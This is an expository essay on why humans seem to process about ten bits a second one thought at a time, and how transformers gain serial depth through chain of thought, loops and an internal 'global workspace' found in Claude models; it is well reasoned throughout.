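Some psychologists think the bottleneck is a habit or strategy rather than a fixed limit. *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (Schumacher et al., 2001) reports that after a few days of practice, some people could do two simple tasks together with almost no delay. But practice might only hide the bottleneck. If it shortens the choosing stage in the example from 200 milliseconds to 50, the first choice ends just as the person finishes perceiving the letter, even with a gap of 50 milliseconds, so the second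 choice doesn't have to wait.

Townsend's warning applies here too, because two choices that share a limited capacity can produce much the same delays as two choices made in turn. If the choices share capacity, the first answer should also slow down when the signals come close together. Experiments have found this slowing in some cases but not in others.

### Ten bits a second

Reaction times show that something has to wait, but not how much a person can get through. Zheng and Meister tried to put a number on this using information theory, which measures information by how much uncertainty it removes. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and 10 bits settle a choice among 1,024. More generally, if the possible actions have probabilities *p*, the uncertainty about what a person will do next is

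*H* = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

Zheng and Meister subtract the part of this uncertainty that is unrelated to the task. The rest is the information the person has processed.

Their main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

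The typist's fingers might limit her speed, so Zheng and Meister looked for cases that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's Cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking. Memory contests are similar. During the timed part, people only look at the material, and they have to recall it minutes later.

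| Activity | What the person takes in or produces | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 characters of 1 bit each | 1 second | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's Cube | one of 2⁶⁵ arrangements | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | one of 2²²⁶ orders | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising ones and zeros | 1,467 digits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

Looking is about as slow as typing, so finger speed can't be the main limit. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that all the rates seem to match, including those of movement and language.

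The senses take in far more information than people act on. Zheng and Meister estimate that each cone, a cell in the eye that responds to light and colour, has about 100 distinguishable levels of output, or 6.6 bits per reading. It can send about 40 separate readings a second, or roughly 270 bits. The six million cones in one eye could together send 1.6 billion bits a second. They round this to 10⁹ and divide it by the 10 bits a second of behaviour to get 10⁸, which they call the "sifting number". A person therefore acts on about one bit in every 100 million that the eye could send.

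### The outer brain and the inner brain

Zheng and Meister describe the brain as working in two modes. The "outer brain" handles the senses and muscles quickly and with many processes running in parallel. The primary visual cortex, for example, has about 10,000 modules of some 100,000 neurons each, and each module analyses one small patch of the scene. The "inner brain" combines a few selected bits of information with goals and memories to decide what to do. It includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which has about as many neurons as the primary visual cortex, roughly a billion, but seems to deal with one task at a time.

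Zheng and Meister dispute the usual explanation for why the brain needs so many neurons, which is that each one is unreliable. They argue that a single fibre from the eye can signal an event to within a millisecond, and that one neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as accurately as the whole monkey. Even if neurons were unreliable, averaging could not account for a ratio of 100 million, since averaging over a hundred neurons already cuts the error tenfold.

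They also reject the idea that the brain keeps spare neurons in case some die. Each point in a primate's field of view has just one retinal neuron of each type, with little overlap, and a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the scene. Many types of neuron in a fruit fly exist in only two copies, one on each side.

Psychologists often say that tasks compete for "limited resources". Zheng and Meister object that nobody has identified the resource, and that neurons are not in short supply. One computer model reproduces many findings about simple decisions with 2,000 simulated neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. A fruit fly flies, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fly brains.

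This argument rules out a shortage of neurons but not a shortage of connections. An office with a thousand telephones and one outside line can make only one outside call at a time. Anyone who thinks limited resources explain why people think about one thing at a time still has to identify which connections in the brain are in short supply.

Zheng and Meister suspect that the inner brain seems simple because experiments on it are simple. They imagine scientists who study the visual cortex by showing a monkey only a large rotating propeller. Most of the neurons would respond, two numbers would summarise their activity, and the scientists would not discover what the visual cortex does. Researchers often study the prefrontal cortex in a similar way, by having an animal make the same two-way choice thousands of times.

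### Whether the figure is right

Zheng and Meister's own survey puts several activities well above 10 bits a second: speech at 39, reading at 28 to 45 and recognising objects at 30 to 50. They respond that these are rough estimates of the same order of magnitude, and that a factor of four hardly matters compared with a factor of 100 million. They also think the speech figure is too high because it doesn't account for much of the redundancy in language.

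The reading figure also looks high. It assumes that a reader takes in 7 to 9 new letters with every glance. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which is about 20 bits a second by the typist's method. In a test of object recognition, viewers saw 16 drawings for half a second, and most could name two. If each name is one of 1,000 possibilities, two names are worth about 20 bits, or 40 bits a second. But people may have continued identifying the drawings after they disappeared, which would make the rate lower.

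Some of the errors make the estimates too low. Zheng and Meister put the information rate of top players of the video game *Tetris* at 7 bits a second, but the figures they use, 36 possible placements and three to four pieces a second, imply 16 to 21.

The choice of units can make a bigger difference. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) puts conscious report at a few hundred bits a second. Its example assumes four words a second, six characters per word and eight bits per character, which gives about 190 bits a second. But eight bits is the space a computer uses to store a character, not the uncertainty that the character removes. At one bit per character, the same speech carries 24 bits a second. Direct measurements of hand movements are closer to Zheng and Meister's figure. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and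 the Mouse* reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for people pointing with a mouse.

### Whether the measure leaves out most of what the brain does

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, accepts the low estimate for conscious tasks. But he told The New York Times (2024) that it ignores the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski developed the objection in a 2025 comment. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, unconscious control of movement uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

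Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, has tried to put a number on posture. If 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions, and the positions can change 10 times a second, describing them takes

14 × 3.32 bits × 10 per second ≈ 465 bits per second

The company has a commercial interest in high data rates. The calculation also treats every joint as independent, but when people walk, their hips, knees and ankles move together in a regular pattern, so one joint's position gives a lot of information about the others.

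In *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* (Neith), Meister says that faster unconscious processing is possible in principle but that he knows of no proven case. One experiment described in *The biological function of consciousness* shows how hard it is to find one. People swung a hammer at a point of light that flashed briefly somewhere along a line. They hit it as quickly and accurately when they had not consciously seen the flash as when they had. So unconscious vision can guide an action, but picking one of, say, 32 places on a line takes only 5 bits, so the result doesn't prove that unconscious processing is faster.

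Sauerbrei's objection still seems right, within limits. Someone who trips while speaking can regain her balance and finish her sentence. Her muscles' corrections are part of her behaviour, and it matters whether she falls. Nobody has measured how much information these corrections carry, so the figure of 10 bits per second is best understood as an estimate for deliberate tasks.

A more basic problem is that the answer depends on what counts as an action. Zheng and Meister admit that a scratch of the toe contains more information when measured in microns than in centimetres. They solve this by setting a task, so that for a typist, pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that this makes 10 bits a second less surprising, because the measure captures only the high-level choice. A skilled Rubik's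 cube solver decides which face to turn, while practised movements, the spinal cord and touch control the grip. Schwarzkopf and Wagemans make a related complaint that neuroscientists in general are not critical enough about which "receiver" or "channel" they are measuring.

To calculate the sifting number, Zheng and Meister exclude everything irrelevant from the typist's output but count the eye's input at full capacity, including visual information unrelated to typing. If they counted only the letters on the manuscript, the input would be 10 bits a second too. The ratio would also be smaller if they measured the input at the optic nerve, which they estimate carries at most 100 million bits a second.

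Much of the ratio therefore reflects how little of a scene matters to any one task. Machines discard information in the same way. AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Zheng and Meister discuss, turns a picture of 1.2 million bits into a choice among 1,000 labels, or about 10 bits. But nobody knows why a brain with room for many such networks doesn't run them side by side on different problems. Meister says in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second.

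### One body, one action

The simplest explanation is that a person has only one body. Nobody can walk left and right at once, so the brain has to choose, and if it reached two decisions at the same time, it might act on neither. This fits tasks that compete for the same muscles, but it doesn't explain why a spoken answer should delay a key press, since the mouth and the hand can move together.

The body's limits also don't explain why people think silently about one thing at a time. A chess player can make only one move per turn, but nothing about her body stops her from considering 50 moves at once before she chooses. Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters consider moves one at a time, although examining them in parallel would be a big advantage. Similarly, listeners at a party follow one speaker, even though overhearing everybody would be more useful.

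### Descent from navigation

Zheng and Meister suggest that thinking evolved from navigation. An early sea animal following a smell was in one place and had to choose one direction, so its nervous system needed to handle only one path. They propose that human thought reuses that system to move through ideas. Memory champions provide some support for this, since they typically remember a list by imagining a walk along a familiar route and placing the items on it. Parts of the cerebellum, long known for controlling movement, also contribute to thinking.

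*Constant Sub-second Cycling Between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus* (Kay et al., 2020) gives more direct support, using recordings from neurons that represent a rat's location. As a rat approached a fork, these neurons alternated between the left and right paths about eight times a second, so they represented one option at a time.

But this account explains at most why the limit arose, not what maintains it. Evolution has changed many other traits since the first animals swam, and an animal that could compare several routes at once would surely have benefited. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the neural mechanism is still unknown.

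### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), proposes a mechanism for why people think about one thing at a time. On his account, the brain contains many specialised processes that work unconsciously and in parallel. They compete for access to a shared workspace, and the process that gains access broadcasts its information to all the others. A person is conscious of whatever is in the workspace. Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later proposed that the workspace consists of neurons with long axons that link the prefrontal cortex to distant regions.

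The theory fits the delay in the two-signal experiments well. Sigman and Dehaene (2008), in *Brain Mechanisms of Serial and Parallel Processing during Dual-Task Performance*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people doing two tasks close together in time. For about a quarter of a second, the brain processed the second signal almost normally. The more widespread wave of activity that normally follows was delayed, as it should be if the signal was waiting for the workspace.

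Other evidence comes from words that flash by too quickly to see. One such word can still speed up a person's response to a related word, but *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* notes that repeated attempts to get such effects from several unseen words together have failed. This suggests that combining words requires the workspace.

Some results count against Dehaene's version. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group that included supporters of rival theories, published tests on 256 people. The theory predicted a second burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture disappeared, but the researchers mostly failed to find one. Pashler and colleagues (1994) tested patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. These patients still showed the usual delay when each half handled one of the two tasks,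 which is hard to reconcile with a workspace in the cortex. The bottleneck may therefore depend partly on structures beneath the cortex, which remain connected.

Global workspace theory also assumes much of what it needs to explain. A radio mast can broadcast many programmes at once on different frequencies, so broadcasting doesn't by itself require a single message. The theory needs to explain why the brain can't do the same.

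### Shared pathways

One possible reason people think about one thing at a time is that different tasks use the same neurons. In *Rationalizing Constraints on the Capacity for Cognitive Control* (2021), Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen argue that sharing neurons makes learning faster, because what a person learns on one task helps with the next. But two tasks that share a pathway interfere with each other if a person does them at the same time, so the brain has to do them one at a time.

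The best-known example of such interference is the Stroop effect. In the original experiment, according to Xie and Alanwar, people took 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain squares and 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 colour words, such as "red" printed in green. Reading the word and naming the ink both lead to saying a colour, and reading, the more practised task, interferes with naming the ink.

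This is the most promising explanation because it doesn't require a shortage of neurons and it predicts which tasks people can combine. After practice, people should be able to do tasks with separate pathways at the same time, as some of Schumacher's participants did. It explains the chess player less well. Considering two moves uses the same knowledge of chess, so interference is likely, but a brain with billions of spare neurons could have developed a second copy of that knowledge. Perhaps learning everything twice was too demanding, but nobody has tested that.

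Two other proposals address only part of the problem. Jiang suggests that the body determines the speed of thought. Muscles contract at similar speeds in all mammals, and brain rhythms have stayed much the same even though brain volume has increased several thousandfold. This could explain why each thought is slow, but not why people have only one at a time. Zheng and Meister suggest that the inner brain needs its billions of neurons to switch rapidly between small tasks. Making tea involves about 45 such tasks, and each needs different information. This could explain the size of the prefrontal cortex, but not why people do the tasks one at a time.

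### Experiments that could locate the bottleneck

Recordings from individual neurons could show whether the second of two choices waits for the first or shares capacity with it. If it waits, the neurons that represent it should stay quiet until the first choice is finished and then become active at the normal speed. If the two choices share capacity, both sets of neurons should become active together but more slowly than usual. Researchers would have to look at each trial separately, because averaging many trials in which activity jumps at different times produces a gradual rise, which would make waiting look like sharing.

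Meister and the neuroscientist Ueli Rutishauser plan to record from people during faster and more varied tasks. Neith describes their work with epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in the frontal cortex to monitor their seizures. The patients will drive a simulated car, so they will have to keep switching between the road, the mirrors and the speedometer. If Zheng and Meister are right about switching, different groups of neurons should become active for different small tasks. If the same few patterns appear throughout, the size of the prefrontal cortex will be even harder to explain.

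Recordings can show where activity is delayed, but not what causes the delay. To find the cause, researchers would have to slow one region at a time in an animal trained to do two tasks. Slowing the bottleneck during the first choice should delay the second response by the same amount when the signals are close together in time, but not when they are far apart. Slowing a region that only perceives the second signal should delay the second response when the signals are far apart, but not when they are close together, as with the faint letter.

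Training could test the shared-pathways account. One group would learn two tasks that use the same mental categories, and another would learn two equally difficult tasks that use different categories from each other. If the account is right, only the first group should still have trouble doing both tasks at once after the same amount of practice. If both groups were equally slow, a general bottleneck would be more likely.

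Testing Sauerbrei's objection would require a separate experiment. A person could type while standing on a platform that tilts at random, and researchers could measure how much information about the tilts appears in her leg movements. If those movements carried 50 bits a second and her typing did not slow down, Meister would have his counterexample.

### Whether machines need the same limit

Neuroscience hasn't explained the central bottleneck, but this gap doesn't support the argument that machines must wait for neuroscience. That argument concerns abilities nobody can explain, and the bottleneck looks more like a restriction. Engineers could build a machine that transcribes a hundred conversations without knowing why people can follow only one at a time.

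Morsella and Poehlman (2013), in *The inevitable contrast*, point out that evolution often produces suboptimal mechanisms, and they quote a roboticist's warning that living things carry "evolutionary baggage" that machines can do without. Zheng and Meister go further and expect machines to excel at every task people now do. They reason that computing power doubles every two years, but this is weak support because a faster machine isn't necessarily more capable. Their example of the strategy game *StarCraft* is better evidence, though only about speed. Tournament organisers let programs compete with people only at a human rate of action.

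Language models inherit some of this limit from their training text. Xie and Alanwar argue that people need shared words because their minds are separate, and that the slow pace of language suits listeners, who take in a few tens of bits a second. Machines still need words to talk to people, but they don't need to communicate that slowly with each other.

The limit may be useful. A mind with a thousand independent lines of thought would need to compare their results and settle on one plan, and a shared workspace might be a good way to do it. Some researchers have looked for a similar structure in language models. If Musslick and Cohen are right, a network that reuses what it has learned across tasks could also face interference when it does several at once. Developers can easily get around this by running many copies of the same trained network, whereas a person can't copy her cortex. But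 the extra copies would not reduce the number of steps that any one line of thought must take in sequence.

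## Whether artificial networks can compute step by step

A transformer performs a fixed number of sequential steps each time it runs, however hard the question. Computer scientists have worked out much of what this prevents it from doing. Most of these limits disappear once the model can write down intermediate results and read them back.

### Why one pass has a fixed serial depth

A transformer with 100 layers processes a one-line question and a 50-page contract through the same 100 layers. The longer input requires more parallel computation in each layer, but no more sequential steps.

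Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, and one of its classes, TC⁰ ("TC zero"), closely fits this kind of machine. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs, each 0 or 1, and tests whether the number of ones is at least, or at most, some fixed value. For example, a gate that tests for at most three ones outputs 0 for 110011, which has four. The number of layers must stay the same for inputs of every length, but the number of gates can grow with the input's length, as long as it grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube.

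*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that transformers of limited precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. "Limited precision" means that the number of binary digits in each internal value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of digits. Real models are more restricted, typically using 16 or 32 digits whatever the input's length. The proof also assumes that the small networks inside each layer need only modest memory, and that the model answers without reading any of its own output. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extended the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses, so coarse rounding doesn't cause the limit.

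The theorem describes inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out a particular model solving hard problems of moderate size. Merrill and Sabharwal also list tasks that a transformer can't always get right in one pass, such as deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given string. These examples depend on the assumption that TC⁰ leaves out some problems that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

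### The parity of eight bits

Some problems that look serial can be solved in parallel. For example, to work out whether the string 10110110 contains an odd number of ones, a person might read from left to right and keep track of "odd" or "even". This takes seven updates after the first bit, and each update depends on the one before.

The work also splits into pairs. Two equal bits give 0 and two different bits give 1:

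10 11 01 10 → 1 0 1 1

10 11 → 1 0

10 → 1

The answer is "odd" after three layers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) points out that a transformer can use this method, which takes log₂ *n* layers for *n* bits, so 1,024 bits take 10 layers and about a million take 20.

Threshold gates can do even better, because they can count. All eight bits go to four pairs of gates. One pair checks for "at least 1" and "at most 1", and the others do the same for 3, 5 and 7. Each pair outputs exactly one "yes", unless the number of ones equals the pair's own number, in which case it outputs two. The string above has five ones, so the pair for 5 outputs two and the total is five. An even number of ones always gives a total of four. One more gate checks whether the total is at least five, so it outputs "yes" only when the number of ones is odd. The same design needs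 only two layers even for a million bits, with a million gates in the first layer, so parity is in TC⁰.

### Shuffling five cups

Suppose somebody shuffles five labelled cups repeatedly and says after each shuffle which position each cup moved to. The task is to work out where each cup is at the end.

Pairing still works, because two shuffles in a row are always equivalent to one shuffle. With enough helpers, 1,024 shuffles can be combined in 10 rounds. But counting no longer works, because the order matters. If the first three cups are A, B and C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B.

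Order matters with four cups too, but constant depth is enough to track them, because shuffles of four objects break down into simpler parts that a circuit can handle by counting. Shuffles of five objects don't. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the five-object problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If circuits of constant depth could track five cups through any number of shuffles, TC⁰ would contain all of NC¹. Most researchers think it doesn't, but no one has proved this, so the claim that a fixed number of layers can't solve the five-cup problem rests on a conjecture.

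Merrill and Sabharwal propose using transformers to look for evidence on conjectures like this one. If a transformer trained on a problem that supposedly separates the two classes worked perfectly on harder cases than it had trained on, that would suggest the conjecture is false.

In practice, five cups are a mild problem for a deep network, because the depth needed grows very slowly with the number of shuffles. Thirty rounds of pairing would cover a billion shuffles. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that a number of layers proportional to log *n* is enough for every problem of this general kind. The repeated squaring described earlier is a much harder case, and nobody knows a method like pairing for it.

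### How written text adds steps

A language model that writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, can take far more steps. It writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each new token goes back in at the first layer. If a model has 100 layers and writes 2,000 tokens before it answers, its computation can pass through as many as

100 layers × 2,000 tokens = 200,000 layers in order

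These numbers are illustrative, and the model gets the benefit only if later tokens depend on earlier ones. The same model runs through only 100 layers in a single pass.

The five cups become easy this way. After each shuffle, the model writes the new order, such as "C A E B D". It then needs only that line and the next shuffle to work out the following order. This update is small enough to do in one pass.

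In 2024, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can, by writing *T* intermediate tokens, solve any problem that a circuit of *T* simple gates can. The same year, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of tokens grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can track any system with a fixed list of states, including the five cups. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows the same way. These problems include repeated squaring and almost everything programmers would call practical. Both proofs use idealised models that can read back as much text as they need, while a real model can read only a limited amount.

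These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Parity is an example of why it might not. A network that works out the parity of seven of the eight bits but ignores the last one is right half the time, no better than guessing. Training follows small reductions in error, and this nearly correct method produces none. Written steps make learning easier if the training text includes them, because each correct update then reduces the error. A network may also learn a shortcut that works on inputs of the lengths in its training data but fails on longer ones.

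### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Developers can use extra computation to process more at once or to take more steps in sequence. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that only more sequential steps will bring progress on many important problems. It compares many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard one. The total work may be the same, but a solver can fill in the blanks of the easy puzzles independently, while each blank in the hard puzzle depends on others.

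Liu and colleagues call a problem "inherently serial" if no circuit of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. By this definition the five-cup problem is parallel, because 10 rounds are enough for 1,024 shuffles. Their clearest example of a serial problem is a row of black and white cells. At every tick, each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight rules cover every combination. One set of eight, called Rule 110, can imitate any computer program. A general shortcut for predicting the row after a thousand ticks would therefore also be a shortcut for running programs. They make a similar argument about colliding particles, long sequences of decisions and mathematical questions.

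They also cite experiments by other researchers. In one study, where networks learned to control a simulated humanoid body, a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, although it had about 1 percent as many weights. On four sets of mathematics problems, language models scored higher when they used a given number of tokens for one long chain of reasoning than when they divided the tokens among several short attempts and took a vote.

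The second result is weaker than it looks, because voting is a poor way of working in parallel. No attempt can use what another has found. The result therefore doesn't cover parallel work in which findings are shared, as when mathematicians split a proof into parts and share their results.

Liu and colleagues argue that mathematical word problems for schoolchildren are inherently serial, since each quantity depends on others and a solver has to work them out in order. That is plausible if the chain of quantities can be any length, but a real word problem might have only six steps, which would fit easily into one pass through a deep network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers the hardest cases of each problem, and that an approximate answer may need far fewer steps. Their conclusions, like Merrill and Sabharwal's list, rest on an assumption that most experts accept but nobody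 has proved.

### Why many steps don't always mean serial depth

Diffusion models, which produce most computer-generated images, start with random noise and remove it a little at a time, sometimes running the same network hundreds of times. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model built on a TC⁰ network can reliably solve only problems that are already in TC⁰, even with unlimited steps, so in this respect the repetition doesn't make the model serial.

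The proof builds on an earlier result about how fast diffusion converges. The gap between what the model produces and what it is aiming for shrinks in proportion to

*d* ÷ *T*

where *T* is the number of steps and *d* is roughly the number of independent ways in which the answer can vary. Making the question longer doesn't change *d* if the answer stays the same size. Some fixed number of steps is therefore accurate enough for questions of any length, and a fixed number of passes through a network of constant depth still has constant depth. The later steps polish the answer without adding new stages of reasoning.

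This agrees with experience. Image quality stops improving after about 300 steps, and one language model of this type did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. Liu and colleagues suggest that their result may also explain why diffusion models have done poorly at long texts. That seems doubtful, because the theorem doesn't apply when *d* grows, as it normally would if a model wrote a longer text.

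### Keeping track without writing everything down

Mozer and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, accept that chain of thought adds serial depth but consider it a wasteful way to do so. Their concern is state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date record of a changing situation. They write it as

*s*ₜ = *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

The new state *s*ₜ depends on the previous state and on the latest input, *x*ₜ. For the cups, *s* is their current order and *x* is the next shuffle.

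A transformer has trouble with this because information inside it moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If it works out the order after the first shuffle in layer 10, layers 1 to 10 can't use that result at the next position, so the updated order appears in layer 11 at the earliest. Each further update needs a higher layer, until the model runs out of layers. Writing the order down solves the problem because the model can then read it as input from the first layer.

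In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, answered questions about a story in which Fred takes a day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. The model recommended footwear for a river bank, then said that Fred would very probably find a cash machine there. An earlier study of a smaller Google model suggests how this kind of error arises. The smaller model identified the right meaning of "bank" only in its later layers, so the earlier layers that processed the next question still treated the word as ambiguous. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

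Writing down the reasoning doesn't always help either. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to think of a number, and it chose 42 in its written reasoning. When the user guessed 42, the model replied "lower".

The five cups also show how much extra computation writing out each step can take. They can stand in 120 different orders, so recording the current one takes less than 7 bits. A recurrent network can keep those bits in its internal state and update them once per shuffle. A language model that writes five letters after each of 1,000 shuffles has to produce 5,000 tokens, which takes 500,000 layers of computation if the model has 100 layers. Mozer and colleagues think it is reasonable to talk to oneself about a calculus problem, but odd to need constant reminders of how two characters in a novel are related.

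Transformers can look back at their entire input, which in many cases is a good substitute for tracking state. In the 1990s, researchers struggled to make recurrent networks remember one early piece of information through a long sequence, whereas a transformer can look it up. People can also read written reasoning and find mistakes in it, an advantage to which Mozer and colleagues give little weight.

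### Recurrent and looped networks

The obvious alternative is to send internal activity from the upper layers back to the lower ones. This makes training slow, because the network has to process positions one after another, whereas an ordinary transformer would process them together.

Some designs try to get both benefits by keeping the updates simple. Mamba's state, for example, changes by multiplication and addition, so a chip can combine many updates in pairs. But Mozer and colleagues note that simple versions of this approach are no more powerful than an ordinary transformer. Allowing negative multipliers can help. If each update can only multiply the state by a number between 0 and 1, the state never changes sign, but a network that can also multiply by −1 can track parity by starting at 1 and flipping the sign at every 1 in the input. This change gives a design called DeltaNet the same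 kind of ability, and it still trains in parallel.

In 2024, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tested several designs on sequences of shuffles of five objects. A traditional recurrent network needed only one layer at every length they tried. Transformers and Mamba needed more layers to stay above 90 percent accuracy as the sequences grew, which is what the theory predicts.

A looped transformer repeats some of its layers before it produces each token. Liu and colleagues count this as a way to solve serial problems, while Mozer and colleagues say it can't track a state indefinitely. Both can be right, because looping 50 times makes the network deeper, but the depth is still fixed unless the number of loops grows with the input. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights. Its scores on some reasoning tests kept rising with more loops, until it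 used about as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights.

Loops make a bigger difference on puzzles. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau described a network with about 5 million weights that repeatedly revises its answer. After training on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles and scrambled versions of them, it solved 87 percent of new ones. A larger network that answered in a single pass solved none. This is strong evidence that repetition helps with such problems, but a network trained only on Sudoku can't do anything else.

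The most direct comparison with written reasoning comes from Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in December 2024. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to feed its final internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word.

| How GPT-2 reasoned | School mathematics problems solved | Average tokens | Logic problems solved | Average tokens |
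|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at once | 16.5% | 2 | 76.7% | 8 |
| Wrote out its steps | 42.9% | 25 | 77.5% | 49 |
| Fed its internal state back | 34.1% | 8 | 97.0% | 14 |

The logic problems required the model to find a path through linked statements such as "every X is a Y". A written step commits the model to one path, while an internal state can hold several possible paths at once, which may explain why Coconut did well on these problems. On mathematics, it used a third as many tokens but solved fewer problems than written reasoning did. These results support the claim that writing is wasteful, but they don't show that a model can do without it.

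### A shared workspace inside language models

Language models also do some serial reasoning within a single pass. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The model answered correctly, and the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in successive layers, in the order the calculation requires, followed by 49.

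The researchers, who work at Anthropic, found these values with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens measures how a small change in the activity there alters the activity in the model's last layers, at the same position and at later ones. It then averages this effect over 1,000 passages of text. Apart from a rescaling step, the result is a score for every word in the model's vocabulary:

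word scores = output weights × average effect × activity in the layer

A high score means the activity tends to make the model output that word, now or later. Averaging picks out what the model is ready to output in general and leaves out effects that occur in only one passage.

The activity the lens can read makes up less than a tenth of the variation in any layer. It is meaningful from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output. Gurnee and colleagues compare it with the shared workspace that global workspace theory describes in the brain.

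To find out whether the model uses this activity, the researchers changed it. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" showed up in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new word 70 percent of the time in both Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

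The researchers also tested whether different processes use the same pattern. They swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and all the answers changed to match. But only 76 of 192 such swaps, which covered countries, months, animals and numbers, worked. Doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for small numbers, so either the lens misses part of the workspace or the model handles small numbers elsewhere.

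Much of what the model does bypasses the workspace. Sonnet 4.5 could name the language of a Spanish passage, and when the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace, it named French. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. They also suppressed the ten strongest workspace patterns at each position. In the most severe version of this test, the model still classified text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions like the spider question fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps held information that the workspace would otherwise have held.

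The workspace also has a limited capacity. While the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens could find only about six of them at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. The model also had trouble doing a multi-step sum without writing out the steps while keeping another idea active, which is at least reminiscent of the human bottleneck.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* for Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of invited responses from outside experts. They welcomed the result as a testable version of their own theory and asked whether an idea enters the model's workspace all at once, as the theory says it does in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. In the early layers the activity varied smoothly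 with the blend, but from about the start of the workspace it jumped to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still see important differences from the brain, above all that the model lacks activity that sustains itself without new input or output.

None of this shows that a language model has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the question. They measured whether information is available for reports and reasoning. Philosophers call this availability access consciousness and distinguish it from how an experience feels. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something is just having it available in this way, so for them the findings bear directly on machine consciousness. Anyone who rejects that view can accept every measurement and still doubt that the model feels anything. When the researchers suppressed the workspace, the models described their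 own supposed experiences in flatter, more mechanical language. But they did the same when describing what other people felt, so the test shows only how the models write about experience.

### How this differs from the brain

Artificial systems can now combine parallel and serial processing well enough that the transformer's parallel design is no longer a good reason to doubt that machines can reason in steps. But they don't combine the two the way the brain does.

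| | Human brain | Language model that writes out its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| How a line of thought continues | activity circulates among neurons, with or without words | each token goes back in at the first layer |
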